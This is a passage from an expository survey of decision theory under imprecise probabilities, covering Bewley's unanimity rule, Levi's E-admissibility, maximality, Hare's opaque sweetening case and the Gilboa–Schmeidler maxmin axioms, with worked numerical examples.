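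Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use gaps of this kind to measure how incomplete a preference is. To measure the incompleteness of beliefs about E, they find all lotteries with known odds that the agent can't rank against a bet on E with the same prizes. Under the unanimity rule, the chances of winning these lotteries run from the lowest to the highest probability of E, so the measure is 0.5 in this example. They measure the incompleteness of tastes separately, by the range of sure amounts that the agent can't rank against a lottery with known odds.

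Under this rule, the range of an investor's beliefs also affects how far prices must move before she changes her investments. Suppose an investor who dislikes risk holds equal numbers of two securities, one paying $1 if E happens and the other $1 if it doesn't. If her probabilities for E range from 0.25 to 0.75, she keeps her holdings as long as the price of the first security is between one third and three times the price of the second. If they range from 0.4 to 0.6, she trades once the price ratio leaves the range from 2/3 to 3/2. A wider range of probabilities also makes it harder to predict what she will buy when she trades.

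Bewley's answer to the puzzle about betting follows from the same gap. Two people will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest. If one person's range is 0.25 to 0.75 and the other's is 0.6 to 0.9, no price for a bet that pays $1 suits both, although they can disagree quite sharply about what to do. If the second range were 0.8 to 0.9, any price between $0.75 and $0.80 would suit both.

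Insurance markets can fail to appear for similar reasons. Take two people with the utility function from the borrowing example. One will have 1 unit in the bad state and 3 in the good state, and the other will have the reverse. If both give the bad state a probability of 1/4, they should trade. For a small amount of cover, the first would pay up to 2/3 of a unit in the good state per unit received in the bad state, and the second would accept anything above 1/6. If both instead think the probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the first will pay at most 0.22 and the second wants at least 0.5, so they do not trade. With a narrower range, from 1/6 to 1/3, they would still trade at any price between 0.25 and 0.4. Whether the market is predicted to fail therefore depends on how wide the range of probabilities is compared with what the two people would gain from sharing the risk.

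An outsider could not improve on the lack of trade by the traders' own standards, because no exchange is better for both of them under all their beliefs. Bewley contrasts this with the maxmin rule, which makes all options comparable by valuing each at its lowest expected value across the set of beliefs. In his diagrams, people who follow the maxmin rule are very likely to buy insurance.

Other economists have applied the approach to finance and contract design. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study the equilibria of an economy of agents with Bewley preferences. Carlier and Dana describe how later work has used such preferences to explain why some people stay out of ambiguous financial markets. However, a lack of trade is weak evidence of incomplete preferences, because people may also fail to trade for other reasons. In *Knight–Walras Equilibria*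 (2016), which does not use Bewley preferences, no trade is again the only equilibrium once the uncertainty is large enough.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a designer, such as a seller, who offers contracts to people with private information. In the standard theory, the designer can typically write contracts that exploit each person's exact beliefs and take all the gains that person's information would have earned them. This still works if the beliefs are slightly uncertain but fails if they are uncertain enough. When different people's sets of beliefs overlap enough, the designer can only offer everyone the same contract.

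Bewley's explanation of rigid wages is more of a sketch. If a firm's prospects are hard to assess, its owners and workers may disagree about the right wage even when they share all their information and agree on what would be fair. Nobody can show who is right, so each side has a reason to exaggerate, and bargaining becomes expensive. Simple long-term contracts reduce that expense. This is plausible, but much of the argument depends on bargaining being expensive, and it would work equally well if bargaining were expensive for other reasons.

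### What counts as the status quo

Two agents with identical beliefs and utilities can behave differently forever because they started with different options. An agent who starts with the sure 0.4 refuses to swap it for the bet on E, while an agent who starts with the bet refuses to swap it for the sure 0.4, since the bet might be worth as much as 0.75.

This also leaves the agent open to influence. If it has nothing and must choose between the sure 0.4 and the bet, inertia does not help it decide, because both are better than nothing. If someone gives it the sure 0.4 first and later offers the bet as a surprise, it keeps the 0.4. Inertia also gives no guidance if the old plan is no longer possible, for example because the sure amount has expired. Only maximality applies then, and it permits either bet.

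Bewley defines the status quo in a lifetime of decisions as planned behaviour. This is a better definition than "doing nothing" because it doesn't depend on which option someone labels as inaction. He adds that inertia makes life simpler, since people change their plans less often and can ignore many new options. But people's plans are often vague and hard for an observer to see. Bewley also expected the strict version to be hard to test, because people in an experiment expect a series of offers and so aren't surprised by them.

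In his reply, Bewley defends inertia as a reasonable habit. He doesn't claim or show that an option deserves extra weight just because the agent already holds it. Inertia is therefore more useful for predicting what people with known plans will do than for advising someone who is unsure whether her plan was a good one.

The theory also predicts less than its rivals. In Ellsberg's urn experiment, it allows someone to choose either a bet on red or a bet on black, so the popular choices neither confirm nor contradict it. Bewley accepts that this may look like a defect, but suspects that real decisions are indeterminate in the same way.

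### When the beliefs almost never agree

The unanimity rule excludes fewer options as the set of beliefs widens. If the probability of E could be anything from 0.001 to 0.999, an agent with a sure 0.01 would refuse to swap it for a bet on E that pays 1. If the set contains every probability distribution, the agent prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well in every state.

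In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that some of our most important choices are close to this extreme. He compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for seriously ill children, for about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it spends between $757 and $3,197 to achieve an outcome as good as preventing the death of a young child. On these figures, the cost of one Make-A-Wish experience would pay for between two and ten such outcomes.

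Mogensen doesn't dispute the figures. His argument is about everything that happens afterwards:

1. Most of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the very long run.
2. The evidence about those effects is thin and conflicting. Saving children may raise the population or, because parents then choose to have fewer children, lower it. A larger population may bring more inventions or do more damage to the environment.
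3. A reasonable set of beliefs should therefore include at least one under which giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
4. Under the unanimity rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good then has no preference for the malaria charity, and maximality permits either donation.

The second and third steps need only tiny probabilities, because the stakes are so large. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This implies that the future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. If a donation raised the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵, the expected loss would be ten lives, enough to cancel the direct benefit of $7,500 worth of bed nets. It's hard to see what evidence could rule out an effect of that size in either direction.

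The third step rests largely on intuition. Mogensen acknowledges that he can't prove the set must be so wide, because there is no accepted account of how sets of beliefs should depend on evidence. One simple proposal is that the set should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin of unknown bias, drawn from an urn in which every coin is matched by another with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet we should assign heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Mogensen also acknowledges that the comparison of two charities may not carry over to a longer list, because a third option could beat Make-A-Wish under every belief. He is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are right, and doesn't recommend Make-A-Wish. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss, and that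 he has no decision theory that supports those rankings without understating how uncertain we are.

Someone who settles on a single probability can reject the argument at the third step. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) describes the orthodox reply of giving precise estimates for all the possible long-run effects. Because evidence is lacking, these estimates are fragile, like the probability of 0.5 for the coin that nobody has tossed. The estimates restore a ranking, but it may depend mostly on numbers that the donor could easily have set differently.

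A defender of the unanimity rule can reply that the problem is in the evidence, and that a rule shouldn't rank options without a basis for doing so. This is fair, but the donor still has to send the money somewhere. Under inertia, someone who already gives monthly to the malaria charity would continue, and so would someone who already gives monthly to Make-A-Wish. Few donors who want to know where they can do the most good will find this helpful.

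### Giving beliefs different weights

Under the unanimity rule, one belief can block a change even if the loss under it is tiny. An agent that holds a sure 0.26 will not swap it for the bet on E, because the bet is worth 0.25 under the most pessimistic belief, although it is worth up to 0.75 under others. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, relaxes the rule by giving each belief p a tolerance η(p). The agent finds f at least as good as g if

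E_p(f) + η(p) ≥ E_p(g) for every belief p.

The tolerance for a belief is the largest expected loss under that belief that the agent will overlook. It is zero for a belief the agent fully trusts and infinite for one the agent ignores. In Faro's example, the head of a central bank may reasonably follow the economists who expect a large gain from a policy, even though some less trusted colleagues expect a small loss.

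Tolerating small losses can make preferences intransitive, because the losses add up. If the agent tolerates a loss of 0.1 under some belief, it may accept g in place of h and f in place of g, losing 0.1 under that belief each time, but be unable to accept f in place of h because the total loss is 0.2. Faro shows that requiring either transitivity or full independence brings back Bewley's original rule. Requiring completeness brings back expected utility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) applies these preferences to decisions that affect several people.

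Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study agents who behave as if they had several selves, each with its own set of beliefs. The agent finds option f at least as good as option g if, for at least one self, f is at least as good as g under every belief in that self's set. With only one self, this is Bewley's rule. If each self has a single belief, f needs to be at least as good as g under only one belief, and the agent's preferences are complete but often intransitive.

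Suppose one self thinks that the probability of E is between 0.45 and 0.75, and another thinks that it is between 0.25 and 0.55. Together they cover the same range as before, but the agent now prefers both bets to the sure 0.4. The first self values the bet on E at 0.45 or more, and the second values the bet against E at 0.45 or more. Each bet is also worth more than 0.4 to the other self under some of its beliefs. The agent still can't rank the two bets against each other. Its preferences therefore depend on how the beliefs are grouped as well as on how far they spread.

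Nakamura and Yanagita also ask what it takes to make such preferences complete. It is enough to let f also qualify when every self has at least one belief under which f is at least as good as g. In the example, each bet then qualifies against the other, so the agent counts as indifferent between them. But it would still count as indifferent if the bet on E came with a bonus of 0.01, even though it prefers the bet with the bonus to the same bet without it. The preference is now complete but no longer transitive, and this "indifference" fails the small-bonus test, just as the inability to rank the bets did.

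## Choosing a best response to at least one belief

Without a coin to toss, an agent that can bet on or against E may still take the sure 0.4 under maximality, even though the sure amount is not the best choice under any belief. Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which forbids it. An option f is E-admissible if the set contains a belief p such that

E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every available option g.

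Under maximality, the agent may use a different belief for each comparison. The sure 0.4 is at least as good as the bet on E when p is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as the bet against E when p is 0.6 or more. E-admissibility requires a single belief under which the option is at least as good as every alternative, and no value of p meets this requirement for the sure amount.

### Levi's reasons and his second step

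Levi introduced the rule in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) for agents who are in suspense between several probability distributions. On his view, such an agent may use any of these distributions to calculate expected utilities, and considerations of expected utility rule out an option if and only if it is best under none of them.

Levi's later paper *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) distinguishes strict Bayesians, who think that an exact probability lies behind a vague judgement, from quasi-Bayesians like himself, who think that there may be none. Both hold that a permissible option must maximise expected utility under some distribution. But a strict Bayesian thinks that an E-admissible option may still be a mistake, because it may not be best under the agent's true probability, whereas Levi holds that there is no hidden probability that could make it a mistake.

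One might object that an option can be a sensible choice even if it isn't best under any belief, just as it can be sensible without being best in any state. For example, if p is 0.5, a sure 0.6 is better than either bet, even though in each state one of the bets pays 1.

Levi has a good answer if the set of beliefs is convex, as he thinks it should be. If an agent takes a weighted average of its beliefs, the result is also a belief in the set. The sure 0.4 is not best under that belief either, so no weights could justify it. The agent could justify it only by giving extra importance to the beliefs under which its choice does badly.

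Schervish and colleagues trace a version of the rule to Savage's discussion of group decisions among people who share the same aims but have different probabilities. If each member of a committee has a probability for E between 0.25 and 0.75, every member would prefer one of the bets to the sure 0.4, although some would choose the bet on E and others the bet against it. A defender of maximality can reply that the committee has not agreed on which bet to take instead. Rejecting the sure amount means taking a bet that some members think is worth only 0.25.

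E-admissibility often leaves several options, so Levi added a second step in which the agent can choose among them by their security. An option's security can be measured by its worst payoff or by its lower expectation. In Ellsberg's urn, both bets in each pair are E-admissible. An agent who measures security by lower expectation then chooses the bet on red over the bet on black (1/3 against 0) and the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow (2/3 against 1/3), which are the popular choices. Measuring security by worst payoff would leave the bets tied, since each may pay nothing.

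Security cannot bring back an option that failed the first step. Without a coin, the bets on and against E tie at a lower expectation of 0.25, and the agent may take either, even though the sure 0.4 is more secure. If the coin mixture is available, it is a best response at p = 0.5, where it ties with both bets. The agent then chooses it at the second step because its lower expectation of 0.5 is higher than theirs.

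The two steps together can make the agent's choices look odd. Offered only the bet on E and the sure 0.4, the agent takes the sure amount, because both options are E-admissible and the sure amount is more secure. Adding the bet against E may lead the agent to switch to the bet on E, because the sure amount then fails the first step. Anyone who thinks an irrelevant third option shouldn't cause such a switch will count this against Levi's theory.

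### Three filters compared

Interval dominance is weaker than both maximality and E-admissibility. It excludes an option only if the option's upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. This test doesn't account for how two options' values may rise and fall together, so it permits a bet on E that pays 1 even when one that pays 1.1 is available. Maximality excludes the smaller bet.

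In an example from Troffaes (2018), *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, each of the three filters gives a different answer. The agent has six options and knows only that the probability p of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at p | Range | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
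| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 to 2.8 | permits | permits | permits |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.2 to 2.88 | permits | permits | permits |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 to 2.7 | permits | permits | permits |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 to 2.3 | excludes | excludes | excludes |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | permits | permits | excludes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | permits | excludes | excludes |

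Option 4 is always worth less than the sure 2.35 from option 5. Option 6 could be worth more than option 5, but option 1 is better than option 6 at every probability in the range. No single option is better than option 5 at every probability in the range. However, option 2 is better than option 5 when p is below 0.4125, and option 3 is better when p is above 0.35, so option 5 is never the best of the six. Option 2 is best when p is below 0.4, option 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when p is above 2/3.

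Option 5 is close to being E-admissible. It is at least as good as option 3 when the probability of heads is 0.35 and at least as good as option 2 when it is 0.4125, a difference of only 0.0625. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, turn this idea into a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. The agent may use different beliefs for different comparisons, as under maximality, but these beliefs must lie within a chosen distance of each other. The criterion is E-admissibility if this distance is zero and maximality if it is large enough. If distance is the difference in the probability of heads, a limit of 0.1 would permit option 5. The same limit would forbid the sure 0.4 in the bets on E, where the two beliefs must be at least 0.2 apart.

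Jansen and colleagues also measure how much of the set of probabilities an E-admissible option is best over. In Troffaes's example, option 3 is best over a range of probabilities about 0.27 wide, option 2 over a range of 0.12 and option 1 over a range of about 0.03. An agent could choose option 3 because its range is the widest. But the width of a range is a poor guide to how credible the probabilities in it are, and treating equal widths as equally important comes close to assuming a uniform second-order probability over the set.

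### Why comparing pairs is not enough

The unanimity rule compares options in pairs, and maximality permits any option that no available alternative is ranked above. E-admissibility can't be reduced to pairwise comparisons. The sure 0.4 is E-admissible when either the bet on E or the bet against E is the only alternative, but not when both bets are available. A rule based on pairwise comparisons that permitted it against each bet alone would also have to permit it against both. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, makes the related point that E-admissibility defines the permissible options directly, without first constructing a preference relation.

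Theorists therefore describe the rule with a choice function, which assigns to each finite set of available options the subset that the agent may choose. This is more informative than a ranking. Suppose one agent treats every probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75 as plausible, and another has heard from two experts and accepts only the two values 0.25 and 0.75. Both agents have the same preferences under the unanimity rule, since adding averages to a set of beliefs never changes those. Now offer each agent the two bets and a sure 0.6:

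- For the first agent, the sure 0.6 is the best option whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible.
- For the second agent, one of the bets is worth 0.75 under each of its two beliefs, so the sure 0.6 is not E-admissible.

Maximality permits the sure 0.6 for both agents. E-admissibility seems too strict for the second agent, because an agent that gave the experts equal weight would value each bet at only 0.5 and take the sure 0.6. This is a good reason to require, as Levi does, that the set include every weighted average of its members, even though averaging can create a correlation that both experts deny.

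E-admissibility does satisfy a form of independence. Schervish and colleagues point out that if two options both fail the test, a random mixture of them also fails. At any given belief, the mixture's expected utility is between theirs, so it is below that of the best option.

A mixture of two E-admissible options need not be E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues prove that a randomised choice is E-admissible exactly when all the options it might select are best under the same belief. In Troffaes's example, the agent may choose option 1 or option 2, but no belief makes both of them best. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth 2 under every belief, while option 3 is worth at least 2.28. An agent that can't decide between options 1 and 2 is therefore not permitted to decide by tossing a coin.

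### When mixtures are available

The disagreement over the sure 0.4 disappears once the agent has a coin, because the coin mixture dominates the sure amount and maximality then excludes it too. This is an instance of a theorem of Peter Walley's. If the agent can choose any mixture of finitely many options, and its set of beliefs is closed and convex, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. (A set is closed if it includes its boundary.)

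One half of the theorem is immediate. If g is best under some belief in the set, no option beats it under that belief, so no option can beat it under all the beliefs in the set. The following proof of the other half assumes finitely many states.

1. Suppose g is not best under any belief in the set. Let m(p) be the most that the agent could gain at belief p by switching from g to another option. Then m(p) is positive for every p in the set.
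2. Because m is continuous and the set is closed, m has a smallest value, m*, and this is also positive.
3. Imagine a game in which the agent chooses a mixture and an opponent chooses a belief from the set. The agent's payoff is its expected gain over g. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, because both players choose from convex sets and the payoff is linear in each choice.
4. By that theorem, the agent has a mixture that guarantees a gain of at least m*, whichever belief the opponent chooses. That mixture beats g under every belief, so g fails maximality as well.

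Switching from the sure 0.4 to the best alternative gains at least 0.1, with the smallest gain at p = 0.5, and switching to the coin mixture gains exactly 0.1 at every p. In Troffaes's example, choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% is worth 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the sure 2.35 from option 5.

In a special case of this result known to game theorists, a player's set of beliefs contains every distribution over what the other players might do. A strategy that is never a best response is then strictly dominated by some mixture of other strategies. If there are several opponents, the set must include beliefs in which their moves are correlated, because the beliefs in which they move independently do not form a convex set. Averaging two such beliefs can make the moves correlated, as averaging the two experts' opinions did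 for X and Y.

The agent with two experts shows why the theorem needs a convex set. No mixture of the bets beats the sure 0.6 under both of its beliefs, yet the sure 0.6 is not a best response to either. Schervish and colleagues show that the theorem can also fail for a convex set that is not closed, although it still holds for open sets if there are finitely many basic options. Their counterexample has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The set contains every belief with p₁ at most 1/3 and p₂ at most 2p₁, apart from those with p₂ exactly equal to 2p₁ and p₁ at most 0.2. The options are:

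- a sure 0.2;
- a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise;
- an option g that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states.

The expected utility of g is 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁, which is at most 0.2 and equals 0.2 only on the edge where p₂ = 2p₁. On the part of that edge in the set, p₁ is above 0.2, so the bet is better than g. Everywhere else in the set, the sure 0.2 is better than g, so g is never a best response. But no mixture beats g throughout the set, because the sure 0.2 only ties with g along the edge, and any mixture that gives the bet some chance is worse than g for some beliefs close to the missing part of the edge.

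Adding the belief (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes g E-admissible, because all three options have an expected value of 0.2 under it. Maximality permits g with or without that belief. The example proves that E-admissibility doesn't reduce to pairwise comparisons even when the agent can randomise freely. This is unlikely to matter in practice, since an agent could hardly learn from evidence whether one boundary point belongs in its set.

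### Axioms for choice functions

Savage's axioms concern preferences between pairs of options, so a foundation for E-admissibility has to start from choices out of larger sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane studied such choice functions in 2010, using options that combine a horse race with a lottery, as Anscombe and Aumann did. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits the three with the first study of how choices behave under E-admissibility, De Cooman with a very general characterisation, and De Bock with axioms for it.

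De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, begins by defining what it means to reject an option. The agent rejects u from a set of options if it is convinced that at least one of the others is better than u, even if it doesn't know which one. In the example without a coin, the agent can be convinced that one of the two bets is better than the sure 0.4 without being able to say which.

An option is desirable, in De Bock's sense, if the agent strictly prefers it to receiving nothing. As in Bewley's theory, positive multiples and sums of desirable options are also desirable, and so is any option that is sure to pay more than some positive amount. De Bock also requires that an agent who strictly prefers an option to nothing would still do so after paying some small enough price. He calls this continuity requirement Archimedean. The agent may not know how small the price must be, which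 allows for sets of beliefs that are not closed, such as the set held by someone who is sure that a coin is biased but unsure how strongly.

He then considers two further properties:

- Binarity: an option is permissible in a set exactly when it is permissible in every pair with another member of the set.
- Mixing: if a combination of several options, each multiplied by a positive number, is desirable, then at least one of those options is desirable.

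An Archimedean choice function that satisfies binarity is maximality for some set of beliefs, and one that satisfies mixing is E-admissibility for some set of beliefs. An agent whose choices satisfy both properties maximises expected utility under a single belief. When mixtures are not available, an agent with more than one belief therefore cannot satisfy both properties.

The dispute over the sure 0.4 is about the mixing property. Exchanging the sure amount for the bet on E gains 0.6 if E happens and loses 0.4 if it does not. Exchanging it for the bet against E does the reverse. Making half of each exchange gains 0.1 whether or not E happens, which is clearly desirable. The mixing property then implies that at least one of the exchanges is desirable too. This is convincing if it means that at least one exchange has a positive expected value under every belief in the set, but less convincing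 if it means that the agent prefers one of them all things considered. A follower of the unanimity rule prefers neither exchange but still likes the combination, just as someone may want a pair of shoes but have no use for either shoe on its own.

*Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2019) shows that under the basic requirements alone, the agent's choices correspond to a set of strict preference orders. Adding the mixing property without continuity gives a set of lexicographic probability systems, in which the agent uses a second probability distribution only to break ties under the first. Adding continuity as well reduces each system to a single distribution.

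### Indecision about values

The graduate considering medical school may be unsure how much she would value being a doctor and how likely she is to finish. Theories of incomplete preferences can represent both kinds of indecision with a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution p and a utility function u. Under the unanimity rule, she prefers one option to another if it has higher expected utility under every pair. Under E-admissibility, she may choose an option if it is best under at least one pair.

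It matters whether the probabilities and the utilities can vary separately. Suppose she has two advisers, and both value the job at 6 and dropping out at 0:

- The first adviser gives her a 0.8 chance of finishing and values finishing at 7, so medical school is worth 5.6.
- The second gives her a 0.5 chance and values finishing at 10, so medical school is worth 5.

Both advisers would take the job. But combining the first adviser's probability with the second's utility gives medical school an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Medical school is E-admissible if her set contains every combination of the advisers' probabilities and utilities, but not if it contains only each adviser's own pair.

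Levi paired every probability in one convex set with every utility in another. *Isaac Levi memorial for IJAR special issue* connects this policy with his separation of facts from values. The policy is reasonable when the graduate is undecided about both probabilities and utilities, because settling one needn't settle the other. It is harder to defend for a panel of advisers, since it would let the panel choose medical school when every member prefers the job.

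Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, explain mathematically what separating probabilities from utilities requires. If the worst outcome has utility zero, multiplying each state's probability by the utility of each other outcome, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives something with the form of a joint probability distribution over states and outcomes. States and outcomes are independent in this distribution if the agent values outcomes the same way in every state. An agent with incomplete preferences has a set of these distributions, and the usual axioms for the separation require the set to be built from independent ones. Averages of independent distributions are usually not independent, so averaging the advisers' two pairs generally does not give another pair of one probability and one utility. Convexity is therefore more controversial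 when tastes are incomplete.

The same framework covers agents who are undecided only about their beliefs or only about their values. Bewley's agent, with one utility function and a set of beliefs, has complete values and incomplete beliefs. The opposite case, with complete beliefs and incomplete values, is also common. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more. This person already knows what both outings would be like, so more information about what will happen would not help.

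### The dollar in the opaque box

When tastes are incomplete, evaluating options under each way of filling the gaps can conflict with comparing them state by state. The philosopher Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening case shows this. You have no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. A fair coin toss determines which item goes into the left box and which into the right. Another coin toss selects the right box, and somebody puts a dollar in it while you watch. You may take one box.

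| | A is in the left box | B is in the left box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the left box | A | B |
| Take the right box | B and a dollar | A and a dollar |

Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option exactly when it maximises expected utility under some coherent completion of your preferences, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences you already have. This is E-admissibility with a set of utilities and a single belief. Bales and colleagues note that Weirich had defended a very similar rule, citing I. J. Good as a predecessor. Write A+ and B+ for the items with the dollar. Then

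- the left box is worth ½u(A) + ½u(B);
- the right box is worth ½u(A+) + ½u(B+).

Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the right box is better under all of them. Prospectism therefore requires you to take the right box, and so does maximality applied to the same completions.

It is also natural to argue that you may take either box. If A is in the left box, you are choosing between A and B+, and if B is in the left box, you are choosing between B and A+. You have no preference in either case. So you know that if you could look inside, you would see nothing wrong with taking the left box. Hare thinks this argument has force and developed a second theory, deferentialism, that accommodates it, though he leans towards prospectism.

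Bales and colleagues argue that the agent may take either box, using a principle they call Competitiveness. An action is competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Under the principle, every competitive action is permissible, provided that the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. This extends ordinary dominance reasoning to outcomes that the agent cannot rank. Taking either box is competitive and therefore permissible, which conflicts with prospectism.

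Hare offers two arguments for taking the right box. One is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and you know of no reason to take the left box instead. Bales and colleagues reply that you prefer having the dollar only if other things are equal, and here they are not, because the dollar comes with a different item. They support this with a case in which counting reasons separately goes wrong. After a fire, a charity offers you one of two boxes. A coin toss decides which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds one for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

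| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the left box | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit voucher |
| Take the right box | Suit voucher, a suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a dollar |

You find the vouchers hard to compare, but you strongly prefer a casual voucher together with a suit to everything else. You should take the left box, since only that box can give you this combination. Yet both boxes give you the same chance of a suit voucher, of a casual voucher and of a suit, and the right box adds a dollar. The case is a good objection to Hare's argument from reasons, but not to prospectism, which assigns utilities to whole outcomes and so can count the value of the combination.

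Hare's other argument compares the two boxes with a single one. Somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to put A or B in a box, then offers you the box with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar. As in the original case, you have equal chances of A+ and B+ if you take the dollar, and equal chances of A and B if you do not. If the possible outcomes and their probabilities determine what you may do, you must also take the right-hand box in the original case.

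Bales and colleagues answer that you should obviously take the dollar with a single box because it makes you better off in each state. That is not true with two boxes. They test the analogy by replacing the coin with a die. If a single box holds A when the die lands six and B otherwise, you should still take the dollar. With two boxes, suppose A goes in the right box if the die lands six and in the left box otherwise. Prospectism then permits the left box, because it has a 5/6 chance of containing A and some completions put A far above B. So prospectism's verdict about two boxes depends on even chances, unlike the intuition about the single box.

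How sensitive that verdict is depends on how far apart the completions can place A and B. If the dollar adds 1 to the utility of either item and q is the chance that A is in the right box, the right box's advantage is

1 + (2q − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)).

If no completion puts the items more than 10 apart, the right box is better under every completion as long as q is between 0.45 and 0.55. Any departure from even chances, however small, would remove the requirement to choose the right box only if the gap between the items could be arbitrarily large.

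A supporter of prospectism can also argue that comparing the boxes state by state discards useful information. Whatever you would lose by getting B instead of A in one state, you would gain back in the other. Since the two states are equally likely, these differences cancel under every completion, leaving the right box ahead by a dollar. The argument is stronger when the choice is repeated many times. Over 100 rounds, always taking the left box would give you about 50 of each item, and always taking the right box would give you about the same plus $100. In a single round you receive only one of the items, so the differences do not cancel, and someone who cares more about the actual outcome than the average may still see nothing wrong with taking the left box.

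Anyone who accepts Competitiveness must give up this way of extending E-admissibility to tastes, but can still use E-admissibility for beliefs. If the agent can rank all outcomes, a competitive action does at least as well as every alternative in each state, so it is a best response to every belief.

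## Choosing for the worst belief in the set

Levi's agent compares lower expectations only after excluding every option that is not best under some belief. The maxmin rule, which statisticians often call Γ-maximin, has no such first step. The agent values each option at its lower expectation,

V(f) = min E_p(f) over all beliefs p in the set,

and chooses the option with the highest value. Because every option gets a number, the agent can rank any two of them and does not need a status quo.

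### From Wald's minimax to a set of beliefs

The rule began in statistics. Wald's complete class theorem usually leaves a statistician with many admissible rules. One way to choose among them is Wald's minimax criterion, which selects the rule δ whose largest risk R(θ, δ) across the states θ is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's opinion that such a rule "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when there is no prior or the experimenter does not know it. One minimax rule estimates a coin's bias by adding √n imaginary tosses to the data.

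Loss is the negative of utility, so minimizing the largest expected loss is the same as maximizing the lowest expected utility. In Wald's version the set contains every distribution over the states, so the worst belief for an option puts all the probability on the state where the option does worst. An agent that knows more has a smaller set. If it knows nothing about E, a bet on E has a lower expectation of 0. If it knows that the probability of E is between 0.25 and 0.75, the same bet has a lower expectation of 0.25. The agent therefore guards against the worst belief in its set rather than the worst outcome, so it values a ticket that wins if a fair coin lands heads at 0.5, even though the ticket may pay nothing.

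### The axioms

In this paper, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, the set of beliefs comes out of axioms on preferences, as a single probability does in the theorem of Anscombe and Aumann. Write f ≿ g if the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g if it prefers f, and f ∼ g if it is indifferent. The mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives, in each state, the outcome of f with chance α and the outcome of h with chance 1 − α. A sure option gives the same outcome, or the same lottery with known odds, in every state. The axioms are:

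- **Weak order.** Preferences are complete and transitive.
- **Certainty-independence.** For every sure option h and every α between 0 and 1, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
- **Continuity.** If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
- **Monotonicity.** If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f.
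- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all options.

Only the second and fifth differ from the usual list. Anscombe and Aumann's independence axiom allows h to be any option, and Ellsberg's urn shows why it matters that h must now be a sure payment. Mixing the bet on red half and half with a bet on yellow gives bet III with half the chance of winning, and mixing the bet on black in the same way gives bet IV with half the chance of winning. Under full independence, anyone who prefers red to black must prefer the first mixture, but the popular choice is the second. The bet on yellow hedges the bet on black, because the chance of winning one rises as the chance of winning the other falls, but it does not hedge the bet on red. A sure payment cannot hedge anything, so certainty-independence allows the popular choices.

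Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a sure option more easily than a mixture of two uncertain ones, so mixing with a sure option is less likely to reverse their preference. Under uncertainty aversion, hedging between two equally preferred options never hurts, while full independence would also rule out any benefit from it.

### From the axioms to a minimum

The proof turns these conditions into a formula in a few steps.

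1. Among sure options, certainty-independence is ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function. By monotonicity, only the utility in each state matters, and an option becomes a list of numbers.
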